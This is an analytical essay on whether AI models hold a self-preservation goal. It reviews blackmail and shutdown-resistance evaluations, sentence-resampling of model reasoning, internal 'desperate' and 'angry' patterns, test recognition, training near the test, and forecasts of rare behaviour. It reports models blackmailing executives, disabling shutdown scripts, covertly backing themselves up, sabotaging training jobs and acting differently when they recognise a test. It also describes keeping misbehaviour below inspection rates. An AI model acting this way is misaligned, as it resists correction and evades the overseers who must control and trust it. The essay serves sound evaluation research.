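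### One line in the system prompt

Critics of the blackmail study objected that the line about the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals" hinted at what the model should do. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, a commenter called 1a3orn imagines a researcher who denies telling an AI to care only about its goal, then admits to giving it instructions that vaguely suggested this.

The best evidence for the objection comes from nostalgebraist's less contrived variants, which presented the replacement as a routine switch to another company's model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in only one of 30 runs, but it tried to undermine the switch in about half of them, for instance by leaking the affair or inventing technical problems. When nostalgebraist removed the line about goals from one variant, the model tried to help the switch succeed in all ten runs and no longer described the change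 as a kind of death in its reasoning.

With no resistance in ten runs, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 28%, so the line probably did make a large difference in that variant. But blackmail persisted without it in the original scenario, as Aengus Lynch had also said. The two results are compatible because a secret shutdown and a hostile executive may suggest self-preservation strongly enough without the line, while a routine software change may not.

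Many other models behaved similarly, but Anthropic gave them the same line, so their behaviour doesn't support Thezvi's argument that the behaviour can't depend too closely on that line. Järviniemi and colleagues provide a better check. Independently of everything else, they varied whether the model got one of five instructions on how to reason, including almost the same line, or no such instruction. These instructions were not among the factors with the largest effects. The line therefore doesn't seem to be a general trigger for misbehaviour, though an average over 11 environments could hide a strong effect in one.

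The answers a model can choose from can matter as much as the wording of a hint. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in detailed dilemmas. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about values, they gave one of those answers in at least 48% of cases. Leaving those answers out of the rankings raised the correlation between one Llama model's stated values and its choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

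When the models could also give such answers in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a preference. The same may happen in a blackmail scenario that closes off every alternative, since a model with no settled preference still has to do something.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

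Researchers had a similar dispute in 2025 over whether models resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that going on to the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script in some runs and kept working, even when instructed in the prompt to allow the shutdown. Many readers saw this as self-preservation.

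Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up and suggested ambiguous instructions as a more ordinary cause. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but didn't make clear which mattered more. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Palisade later reported that some other models still sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, and that the rate depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

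The results with the clarified prompt are strong evidence against a desire to survive that overrides instructions, at least in those three models. They are weaker evidence that the models have no desire to survive at all, because a clear instruction could outweigh a modest aversion to shutdown. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate also fell sharply when the prompt forbade blackmail, but that alone doesn't show that the model had no other motive.

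Testers could separate the explanations by scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem. A model that only wanted to finish its task would then have no reason to interfere, but one that wanted to stay in operation still would. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases where interference can change the outcome with cases where it can't. They also point out that a model that rarely interferes with shutdown scripts might be reluctant to tamper with processes that people have set up. Such a model might still protect itself against a threat that looked nothing like a shutdown script.

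Unclear instructions are a less natural explanation for one run that Lynch and colleagues describe. They had told Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully with any shutdown. When the operator asked it to wind up its work, it wrote that it first needed to back itself up, and it copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove the copy, it took down the visible request for readers to save it and secretly made another. No unfinished task required this. But this is one transcript from a deliberate search for failures. Without a comparison run in which the backup would be useless, it supports little more than an apparent goal in that run.

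### When sensitivity to the prompt counts in favour of a goal

A prompt can strongly affect a model's behaviour even if the model has a goal, though some critics treat any such effect as evidence that it has none. A person running for a train will stop when a loudspeaker announces its cancellation, because the announcement removes their reason for running. If they kept going, we would doubt that they were trying to catch the train.

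A model with a goal should be sensitive to information about what its acts will achieve. The main reason to think the judges had a goal is that their labels changed when one sentence about the consequences changed. We would have less reason to ascribe a goal to a model that gave 85.6% wrong labels whatever the consequence.

Instructions are a more difficult case, because an instruction both changes the wording of the prompt and gives a cooperative model a reason to act. If a model stops resisting shutdown when the prompt gives shutdown priority over the task, it may have been trying to do what its user wanted all along. In that case, saying that the model merely followed its prompt also ascribes a goal to it, though a much less alarming one than survival. A model with this goal should stop resisting whenever the instructions are clear, including in scenarios that don't involve maths problems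 or shutdown scripts.

This defence of goals could easily excuse too much, because someone who has seen a result can nearly always invent a reason why an edit was relevant to the goal. If the rate falls when the emails mention a different month, they could say that the new date made the model's replacement seem further away. A goal that fits every result predicts nothing, so a tester has to say before the runs which edits should matter and in which direction. If the tester hadn't named the date in the blackmail emails, it would count as irrelevant, and a large effect from changing it would be evidence against the goal.

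## Whether the reasons written in a run caused the act

Testers who edit a scenario have to run it many more times. Many readers of the blackmail transcripts take a shorter route to the model's goal and look at what the model wrote before it acted. Their argument goes:

1. In its reasoning, the model writes that self-preservation is critical.
2. It then blackmails the executive who is about to shut it down.
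3. The reason it wrote caused the blackmail.
4. Therefore, the model blackmailed him in order to preserve itself.

Anyone can check the first two steps in the transcript, but the third is an assumption. Anthropic makes this assumption when it writes that models "reasoned their way" to harmful acts, although it warns in the same study that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its output.

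A sentence can come before an act without causing it. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates. They found that runs containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The same could be true of the sentence "Self-preservation is critical." The emails may already have made a threat likely, and the model may have written a reason that fit the threat.

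The reasons a model writes in a run could have caused the act, since what it has already written can change what it does next. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they need experiments to find out whether it does.

The answer also affects what we can learn by counting. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain blackmail, and the model mentions its survival in 15 of those. If the sentences about survival had no effect, we can't conclude that 15% of runs aimed at survival and 5% at something else. (The same doubt applies to the runs in which Claude Opus 4 called the scenario real and blackmailed more often.)

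### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Macar and colleagues tested the assumption on a version of the blackmail scenario. In this version the model has no assigned goal, but it reads in emails that its replacement will have different priorities. They used four models with publicly available weights: Qwen3-235B, a smaller Qwen model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and split the reasoning into sentences. Another language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

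They then measured the effect of each sentence as follows:

1. They cut the run just before the sentence and kept everything up to that point.
2. They had the model write the rest again 100 times.
3. They selected the continuations in which the new sentence at that point had a different meaning. To compare meanings, they used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are.
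4. A judge sorted the outcomes into the six categories from acceptance to explicit blackmail.
5. They compared these outcomes with those of continuations that kept the original sentence.

The new sentence is one the model might well have written at that point, so it fits the surrounding text. This fit affects how much a sentence changes the model's behaviour. In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs barely changed the blackmail rate, while resampled sentences with similar meanings changed it much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as if nothing had changed after about a quarter of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

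To compare two sets of outcomes, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If outcome $k$ has probability $p_k$ without the sentence and $q_k$ with it, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that, with the sentence in place, 80% of continuations contain blackmail. If the rate without it is 60%, and we count only blackmail and its absence, the divergence is

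$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105.$$

If the rate without the sentence is 78%, the divergence is only about 0.001. The measure has no sign, so a large value shows that a sentence mattered but not whether it made blackmail more or less likely.

### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning once may not remove the idea. If "I must prevent the wipe" is deleted, the model may write "I can't let them wipe me" three lines later. The outcome would then stay the same even if the idea helped cause it.

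Macar and colleagues therefore search each continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears. The number of times it comes back is its resilience. They also measure a sentence's effect with counterfactual++ importance, which is the same KL divergence computed only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

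Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models and disappeared after about one to four attempts. On the refined measure, their effect was about 0.001 to 0.003. In the example above, an effect of that size would mean a blackmail rate of 77% or 78% instead of 80%. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose Kyle's affair, were harder to remove and had larger effects. Inserting extra sentences about self-preservation also made almost no difference, whether Macar and colleagues wrote them by hand or obtained them by resampling.

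They suggest that these sentences are more like rationalisations than causes, and that the blackmail results from noticing the leverage and making a plan.

### Why planning sentences score higher

The contrast with planning sentences is less informative than it looks. A run in which the model never writes a plan to threaten Kyle will seldom end in a threat, because writing the plan is most of what making the threat involves. The refined measure counts only runs where the plan never returns, so it mostly selects runs without blackmail, and planning sentences are almost certain to score highly. The simpler measure, which doesn't select runs this way, showed fairly similar effects for all the categories.

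The finding that the self-preservation sentences had a small effect is more reliable. If the model tended to blackmail only in runs where it wrote about survival, blackmail would be much rarer in runs where that idea never returned, whether or not the sentences caused it. The refined measure would then have shown a large effect, but it showed a small one. So in these continuations, talk of survival seems to be a poor predictor even of which runs will end in blackmail.

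However, the published figures are averages over whole categories of sentences, which can hide a few important ones. If one sentence in fifty changed the blackmail rate from 50% to 72% and the others did nothing, the average effect would be only 0.002. The method also leaves everything before the cut in place. If the model mentions its survival near the start and again near the end, removing the second mention leaves the first, which may be enough to produce the same outcome.

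The categories also overlap. One of Macar and colleagues' examples of a planning sentence describes a threat to expose the affair unless Kyle "cancels the wipe", which already includes the aim of stopping the shutdown. They label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasises survival, but a plan can serve that aim without emphasising it. Their result therefore concerns declarations such as "My primary goal is survival", and is weaker evidence about whether the runs aimed to prevent the shutdown.

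### A motive that is never written down

When Macar and colleagues remove a sentence about survival from the model's written reasoning, the model still has the emails about Kyle's plan to wipe it at five o'clock and the prompt's instruction to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. If the threat in the emails motivates the blackmail directly, a sentence acknowledging that motive may have no further effect.

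Macar and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that models often have to write out their goals and conclusions to solve complex problems. If survival were important to the decision, focusing on it in the reasoning ought to have changed what the model did next, but it didn't.

This argument is reasonable for plans, since the model has to work out whom to write to, what to threaten and when. It is less convincing for motives, because the emails already suggest the simple aim of avoiding the wipe, and a model may not need to write that down to act on it. We would therefore expect planning sentences to matter more than statements about wanting to survive, even if the model did aim to survive.

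Smith and colleagues argue that current models struggle to deceive in complicated ways without writing about it, so a clear statement of intent in the reasoning is useful evidence of deception. But a researcher who relies only on such statements will miss every deception that the model doesn't write about.

Macar and colleagues also show how something can influence a model's answer without the model mentioning it. They gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a run in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish it 100 times, and repeated this with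 longer and longer parts.

The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts in such reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. They call this nudged reasoning, because the hint biases many small choices in the reasoning.

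A survival motive could work the same way, by making a model slightly less likely to look for alternatives and slightly more likely to return to the affair. Removing sentences one at a time would then have little effect, even though the motive influenced the whole run. Given the hint experiment, small effects from removing single sentences are therefore weaker evidence that the model had no such motive.

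A sentence that causes a decision may not reveal why the model wrote it. In the job-candidate test, the candidate's name implied an ethnicity and a gender, which the model almost never mentioned. But the name affected which sentences the model wrote about the same résumé. In a statistical analysis, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. For example, a remark that the candidate might be too senior can lower the chance of an interview without showing why the model made it.

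### The stated reason and the goal

There is fairly good evidence that the stated reason had little effect on what these four models did in this scenario, but much weaker evidence that they had no goal of survival. In their discussion, Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether current models preserve themselves.

The choice of models also limits how far the result applies. Anthropic measured a blackmail rate of 79% for DeepSeek-R1 when it faced both a threat and a goal conflict, and 66% with the threat alone. For Qwen3-235B, the rates were 9% and about zero, so that model showed little sign of a survival motive. Anthropic didn't test the other two models in the resampling study. The study also didn't include Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed more often than DeepSeek-R1. Its statements about survival might have had a larger effect,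 or they might have been just as easy to remove.

Even a large effect wouldn't have shown that the model had a goal of survival, because statements about wanting to survive might lead to blackmail only by making the text read more like a story about a rogue machine. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would still have to change the threat itself.

### Causes inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotions, using stories the model wrote about characters experiencing them. The researchers then gave the blackmail scenario to an early, unreleased version of the model. The "desperate" pattern became much stronger as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail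 Kyle. The pattern returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

This version blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, though Anthropic says the released model rarely does. The rate rose when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern and fell when they strengthened the "calm" one. The patterns can therefore influence blackmail, but these experiments don't show how much of the original 22% was due to desperation, because a pattern may have less effect at its ordinary level than when it is strengthened.

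In a separate test with impossible coding tasks, strengthening the desperate pattern made the model cheat more often, in some cases while its reasoning still read as calm and methodical. Anthropic describes this mismatch only for the coding tasks, but the result shows that an internal state can change how often a model misbehaves without being visible in its text.

Desperation is not a goal, however, since a desperate character might want to survive, finish a task or protect a company. The pattern also became active when the model read Kyle's own desperate emails, so it doesn't belong only to the character that the model is playing. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the Anthropic study, argues more broadly that the patterns affect Claude's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things.

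The results for anger are more informative about goals. Moderately strengthening the "angry" pattern increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. A model steadily aiming to stop the shutdown would have had good reason to keep the secret while it was still useful, so the behaviour in those runs looks more like retaliation than self-preservation. But the researchers produced this behaviour artificially, so we can't infer from it what the model was aiming at in ordinary blackmail runs.

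### How often stated reasons are real causes

Other studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether written reasoning reports real causes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests the steps that small models write while answering multi-step questions. Its method changes the model's internal activity at a stated step and checks whether the answer changes as that step would predict. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed, compared with 54.8% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In the smaller model, the share fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones.

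For Qwen3-4B, the more common method, editing the text and checking whether the answer changes, gave a higher figure of 88.2%. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives one reason such tests can exaggerate the effect of the reasoning, which is that disrupting its format can change a model's behaviour whatever the reasoning contains. It also compares partial reasoning with neutral filler and finds that the content has a modest but reliable effect. Kang, Musker and colleagues, in *Schrödinger's CoT*, likewise argue that measuring the effect of a chain of thought alters that effect.

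These figures can't be applied directly to motives. If a model has to work out which country a city is in before it can name the currency, its answer depends on getting the country right, but it can write a threat without first stating that it values its survival.

Models also often fail to mention influences on their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. If models disclosed motives about as rarely, most runs with a survival motive would contain no mention of it, though nobody has shown that models disclose hints and motives at similar rates.

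Some evidence also favours stated reasons. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model explains its answer to a question, and a second model reads the explanation and predicts how the first would respond to a related question with some details changed. The second model predicts better from the first model's explanations than from those of other models that gave the same answer, even when those models are stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

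Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet offer an easy replacement. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, AI predictors judged whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Predictors with such tools did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

*Model Incrimination* covers how to establish whether a concerning act came from malign intent. It starts by generating hypotheses about the cause, including innocent ones such as confusion. A stated reason is a useful source of hypotheses even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, "Self-preservation is critical" and "Kyle's shutdown would harm the company" suggest different explanations for a threat, and these explanations predict different behaviour when a shutdown would clearly benefit the company.

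## What a low or zero rate shows

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs on Anthropic's blackmail evaluation. Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on it. The newer models could still have a goal of self-preservation. They might blackmail too rarely for the test to catch, or only in other scenarios. They might also prefer to stay in operation but be unwilling to use threats to do so.

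The longer version of the post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of that last possibility. After further training, an experimental model considered five responses to its shutdown, including blackmail, and chose to comply. It wrote that it should accept legitimate decisions "even when they conflict with my preferences". That sentence may not reflect what caused the choice, just as "Self-preservation is critical" may not explain a threat. Still, we can't tell from a count of threats whether training removed a preference for staying in operation or only made other considerations outweigh it.

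### How much a zero rules out

If a model's true blackmail rate is 3%, the chance that 100 independent runs contain no blackmail is $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8%. A tester who finds none can therefore reject rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For $n$ runs with no blackmail, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large. The upper end of the Wilson interval, which is $z^2/(n+z^2)$ when the count is zero, is a little higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

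| Runs, none with the behaviour | Highest rate not rejected | Upper end of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.38% |

So a model with a perfect score over 100 runs might still blackmail about once in every 30.

Pooling the runs of several models limits only their average rate. In the training-job scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran 20 times per model, ten of the twelve models never sabotaged the job covertly. Those 200 runs put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the ten models' average rate. But if one of them had a rate of 14% and the others zero, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no covert sabotage in the 200 runs.

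### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training reduce misbehaviour. They measured its average rate across three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 22%.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it reasoned more about ethics. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

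The drop from 22% to 3% shows that two sets of transcripts with the same good behaviour can have quite different effects. It doesn't show how the blackmail rate changed across released models, because the figures come from experimental versions of Sonnet 4 and cover three kinds of misbehaviour.

The test can't show whether such training removed the disposition to misbehave or only masked it. To find out, a tester has to look at situations unlike those in training, where a masked disposition is more likely to show.

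Kutasov and colleagues did this with an automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios didn't improve the results of that assessment. They conclude that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement on the three tests with one twenty-eighth of the text, and it also improved the results of the wider assessment.

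Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Its near-zero rate is therefore weaker evidence about its general behaviour than Opus 4.5's rate of zero is about that of Opus 4.5. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. It also covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 kept a hidden wish to survive.

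Training may also remove a disposition from one character and leave it in others. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a research-sabotage scenario when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the older models treated such prompts as the start of a dramatic story and acted as they expected an AI in that story to act. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

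This supports the idea that the threats came from continuing a familiar story. It doesn't exclude a change in the model's values, because the documents and stories also teach how an AI ought to act. Either way, a zero for the default assistant leaves open what the same weights would do in another role. (The original scenario at least tests a different name, since it calls the model Alex.)

### When the model recognises the test

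The perfect scores begin with Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic had earlier warned against relying on that model's results. Willison quotes the model's October 2025 system card, in which Anthropic declined to report full results on an expanded set of these tests. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the tests even when it didn't write this. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation of this kind.

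Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an even larger test, in which Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice across about 52,000 prompts. The Haiku 4.5 card describes the set of tests as many similar variants of three core scenarios. The result is therefore a precise measure of behaviour in those scenarios but little evidence about behaviour in others. Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely than earlier models to consider that it was being tested.

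Suppose a model with a survival goal would blackmail in 20% of the runs it believed were real and in none of those it believed were tests. If it believed every run was real, the probability of no blackmail in 100 runs would be $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. If it recognised every run as a test, the probability would be 1, the same as for a model without the goal. Seeing no blackmail in 100 runs would therefore rule out that the model both had this goal and believed the runs were real, but not that it had the goal.

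Anthropic tried to find out how Sonnet 4.5 would behave without this recognition. The researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed related to artificial situations. They obtained one, for example, by comparing its activity on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario with its activity on a sentence announcing a real one. They then suppressed these patterns, one at a time, while the model worked through the tests:

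| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios similar to its training (100 prompts) | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | not reported for this comparison |

The researchers ran the 100-prompt test at temperature zero, so its percentages are shares of prompts that led to misbehaviour and don't measure variation between runs on one prompt. Suppressing ten random patterns in the same test led to no misbehaviour, which suggests that an arbitrary disturbance to the model wouldn't have caused the increase.

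If recognition had merely masked Sonnet 4's old disposition, removing recognition should have brought the rate back to roughly Sonnet 4's. On the first test it nearly did, since 9 prompts in 100 is too close to 11 in 100 to tell apart. On research sabotage, the rate stayed far below Sonnet 4's. So recognition seems to explain part of the improvement, and the share differs from test to test. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion.

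The 8–9% figure may be too high, because it is the highest result from 14 patterns and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the suppression to get visible effects. It could also be too low if the suppression left some recognition in place.

Lynch and colleagues mention a later experiment on the original blackmail scenario, in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore depended partly on that recognition. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports a similar finding about another method, deliberative alignment, which greatly reduced scheming. Some covert actions remained, and part of the improvement came from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

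With its recognition of tests suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with a leading scenario. Anthropic found little sign of it pursuing aims of its own, so the results don't show that it had a hidden goal of survival. The company suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. It also found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, though it acknowledges that the search was far from conclusive.

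### Other behaviours that still occur in some runs

Models that never blackmail on the original evaluation may still act without permission elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues counted three behaviours in their 2026 scenarios: interfering with an AI training job without authorisation, altering company records that could be legal evidence, and sending confidential information outside the company. These are the counts out of 20 runs for six of the models:

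| Model | Interfered with training | Altered records | Sent information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

A zero in one column predicts little about the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records, but it interfered with the training job in more than half of its runs. The acts also differ in kind. The Claude models told the team when they interfered, whereas 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 interventions were covert. Altering the records helped a user who had asked for it, so that column measures harmful obedience more than the model's own goals.

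Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but are too few to rank models. Claude Opus 4.7 sent information outside in 3 of 20 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 5% to 36%. Opus 4.8 did so in none of 20, but its interval extends to 16%, so the two true rates could easily be the same.

Opus 4.5's zero in the last column also depends on the version of the scenario. In earlier versions, where a human colleague played a more active part, the model sent information outside more often. A tester who saw only the final version might conclude that the model had no tendency to do this.

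*Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models. In ten of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The rate differed a great deal between models. Nine of the ten cases came from 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

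Even the 21% is an imperfect estimate of a propensity. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used material an earlier one had left, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also switched off safety filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope.

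AISI explains the actions as attempts to complete the assigned task, which fits the evidence better than a survival goal does. Taking the incident seriously doesn't require assuming a standing goal. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

### Rare behaviour at scale

A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per use should occur about 100 times in 100 million uses. The expected count is the same whether the behaviour comes from a goal, a misread instruction or an unlucky token, and the cause would matter little to the people harmed. A test of 100 runs has a 0.01% chance of revealing the behaviour. A tester would need about three million runs without a case to reject a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence.

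A model could also keep the rate low deliberately. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic considers a model that inserts a security flaw into about one in a million coding tasks, a rate so low that the behaviour would probably go unnoticed until after release. To test whether models could act this rarely, Anthropic told them how many times it would run them and that it would inspect 10% of the runs. Each model had to output a certain word at least once, but never in an inspected run.

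A model that could draw perfect random numbers would do best by aiming to produce the rare output two or three times across all runs, and would succeed about 70% of the time. None of the models succeeded reliably when there were more than 1,000 runs. Those models are therefore unlikely to be keeping a behaviour rare on purpose, though it could still be rare by accident, which doesn't require this skill.

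In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate rare risks from far fewer runs. A prompt that produces no misbehaviour in one run may still produce it in another, and they call the probability that it does so in any given run its elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest. They measure it for several hundred prompts and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

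Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from those ten values. Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 0.01%, and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. The left-hand side then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 0.75. Among 10,000 prompts, the worst should have a probability of about 0.6%, and among 100,000, about 2%. None of the tested prompts would come close to that.

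If a deployment uses each of $n$ prompts once, the probability of at least one case is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. This can be high even if every $p_i$ is tiny. A million prompts at one in a million each give about 63%.

The forecasts worked fairly well for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. They also tested self-preservation and power-seeking, but only with multiple-choice questions and a Claude model from 2024. In these tests, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no tested prompt had reached 50%. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

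The method assumes that the tested prompts and the prompts in real use come from the same distribution. New uses or hostile users can break this assumption. Invented scenarios can also break it if the model tells them apart from real work and behaves better in them. The forecast also assumes that the smooth trend in the ten highest values continues. If a model misbehaves only in one kind of situation and the sample doesn't include that kind, those values won't reflect the misbehaviour.

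Jones and colleagues don't need to claim anything about goals to make their forecasts, but such a claim could help with untested situations. If a model had a survival goal, testers should check situations where misbehaviour would keep it in operation, even if the rate was zero on every prompt so far.

### Holding 96% and 0% to the same standard

Some critics argue that the 96% blackmail rate is no evidence of a goal because the scenario was so contrived. If behaviour in this scenario reveals nothing about what a model wants, then the zero rates of later models on the same test are no evidence that those models lack the goal.

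A result is evidence for a goal only if it is more likely with the goal than without it. Suppose a model fails a test if it blackmails in many runs, and a model with a survival goal has a 90% chance of failing. If a model without the goal also has a 90% chance of failing, then failing is no evidence of the goal. Passing is then no evidence against the goal either, because both models have a 10% chance of passing.

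The two results can still differ in strength as evidence. A critic might argue that the scenario pushes models so hard towards blackmail that 60% of those without the goal would fail too. A failure would then multiply the odds that a model has the goal by only $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, while a pass would multiply them by $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, so a pass would be much more informative. This position is reasonable, but a critic who takes it has to accept that the failure was at least weak evidence of a goal.

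A pass is also much weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on very similar scenarios or the model recognises the test, because the model may then be almost certain to pass with or without the goal. By this standard, Opus 4.5's 0% rate is stronger evidence than Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate, but Kutasov and colleagues say that even the 0% rate does not guarantee safety in all situations.

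The same standard applies to people who read the 96% rate as evidence of a wish to survive. They should treat a later rate of zero as evidence against that wish, unless they have a specific reason to discount it. One such reason is that the model may have recognised the test, and the suppression experiments give this some support. But anyone who gives that reason accepts that a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets the scenario. They must then ask whether Claude Opus 4 interpreted the emails as a real threat or as the opening of a story about a machine that fights back.
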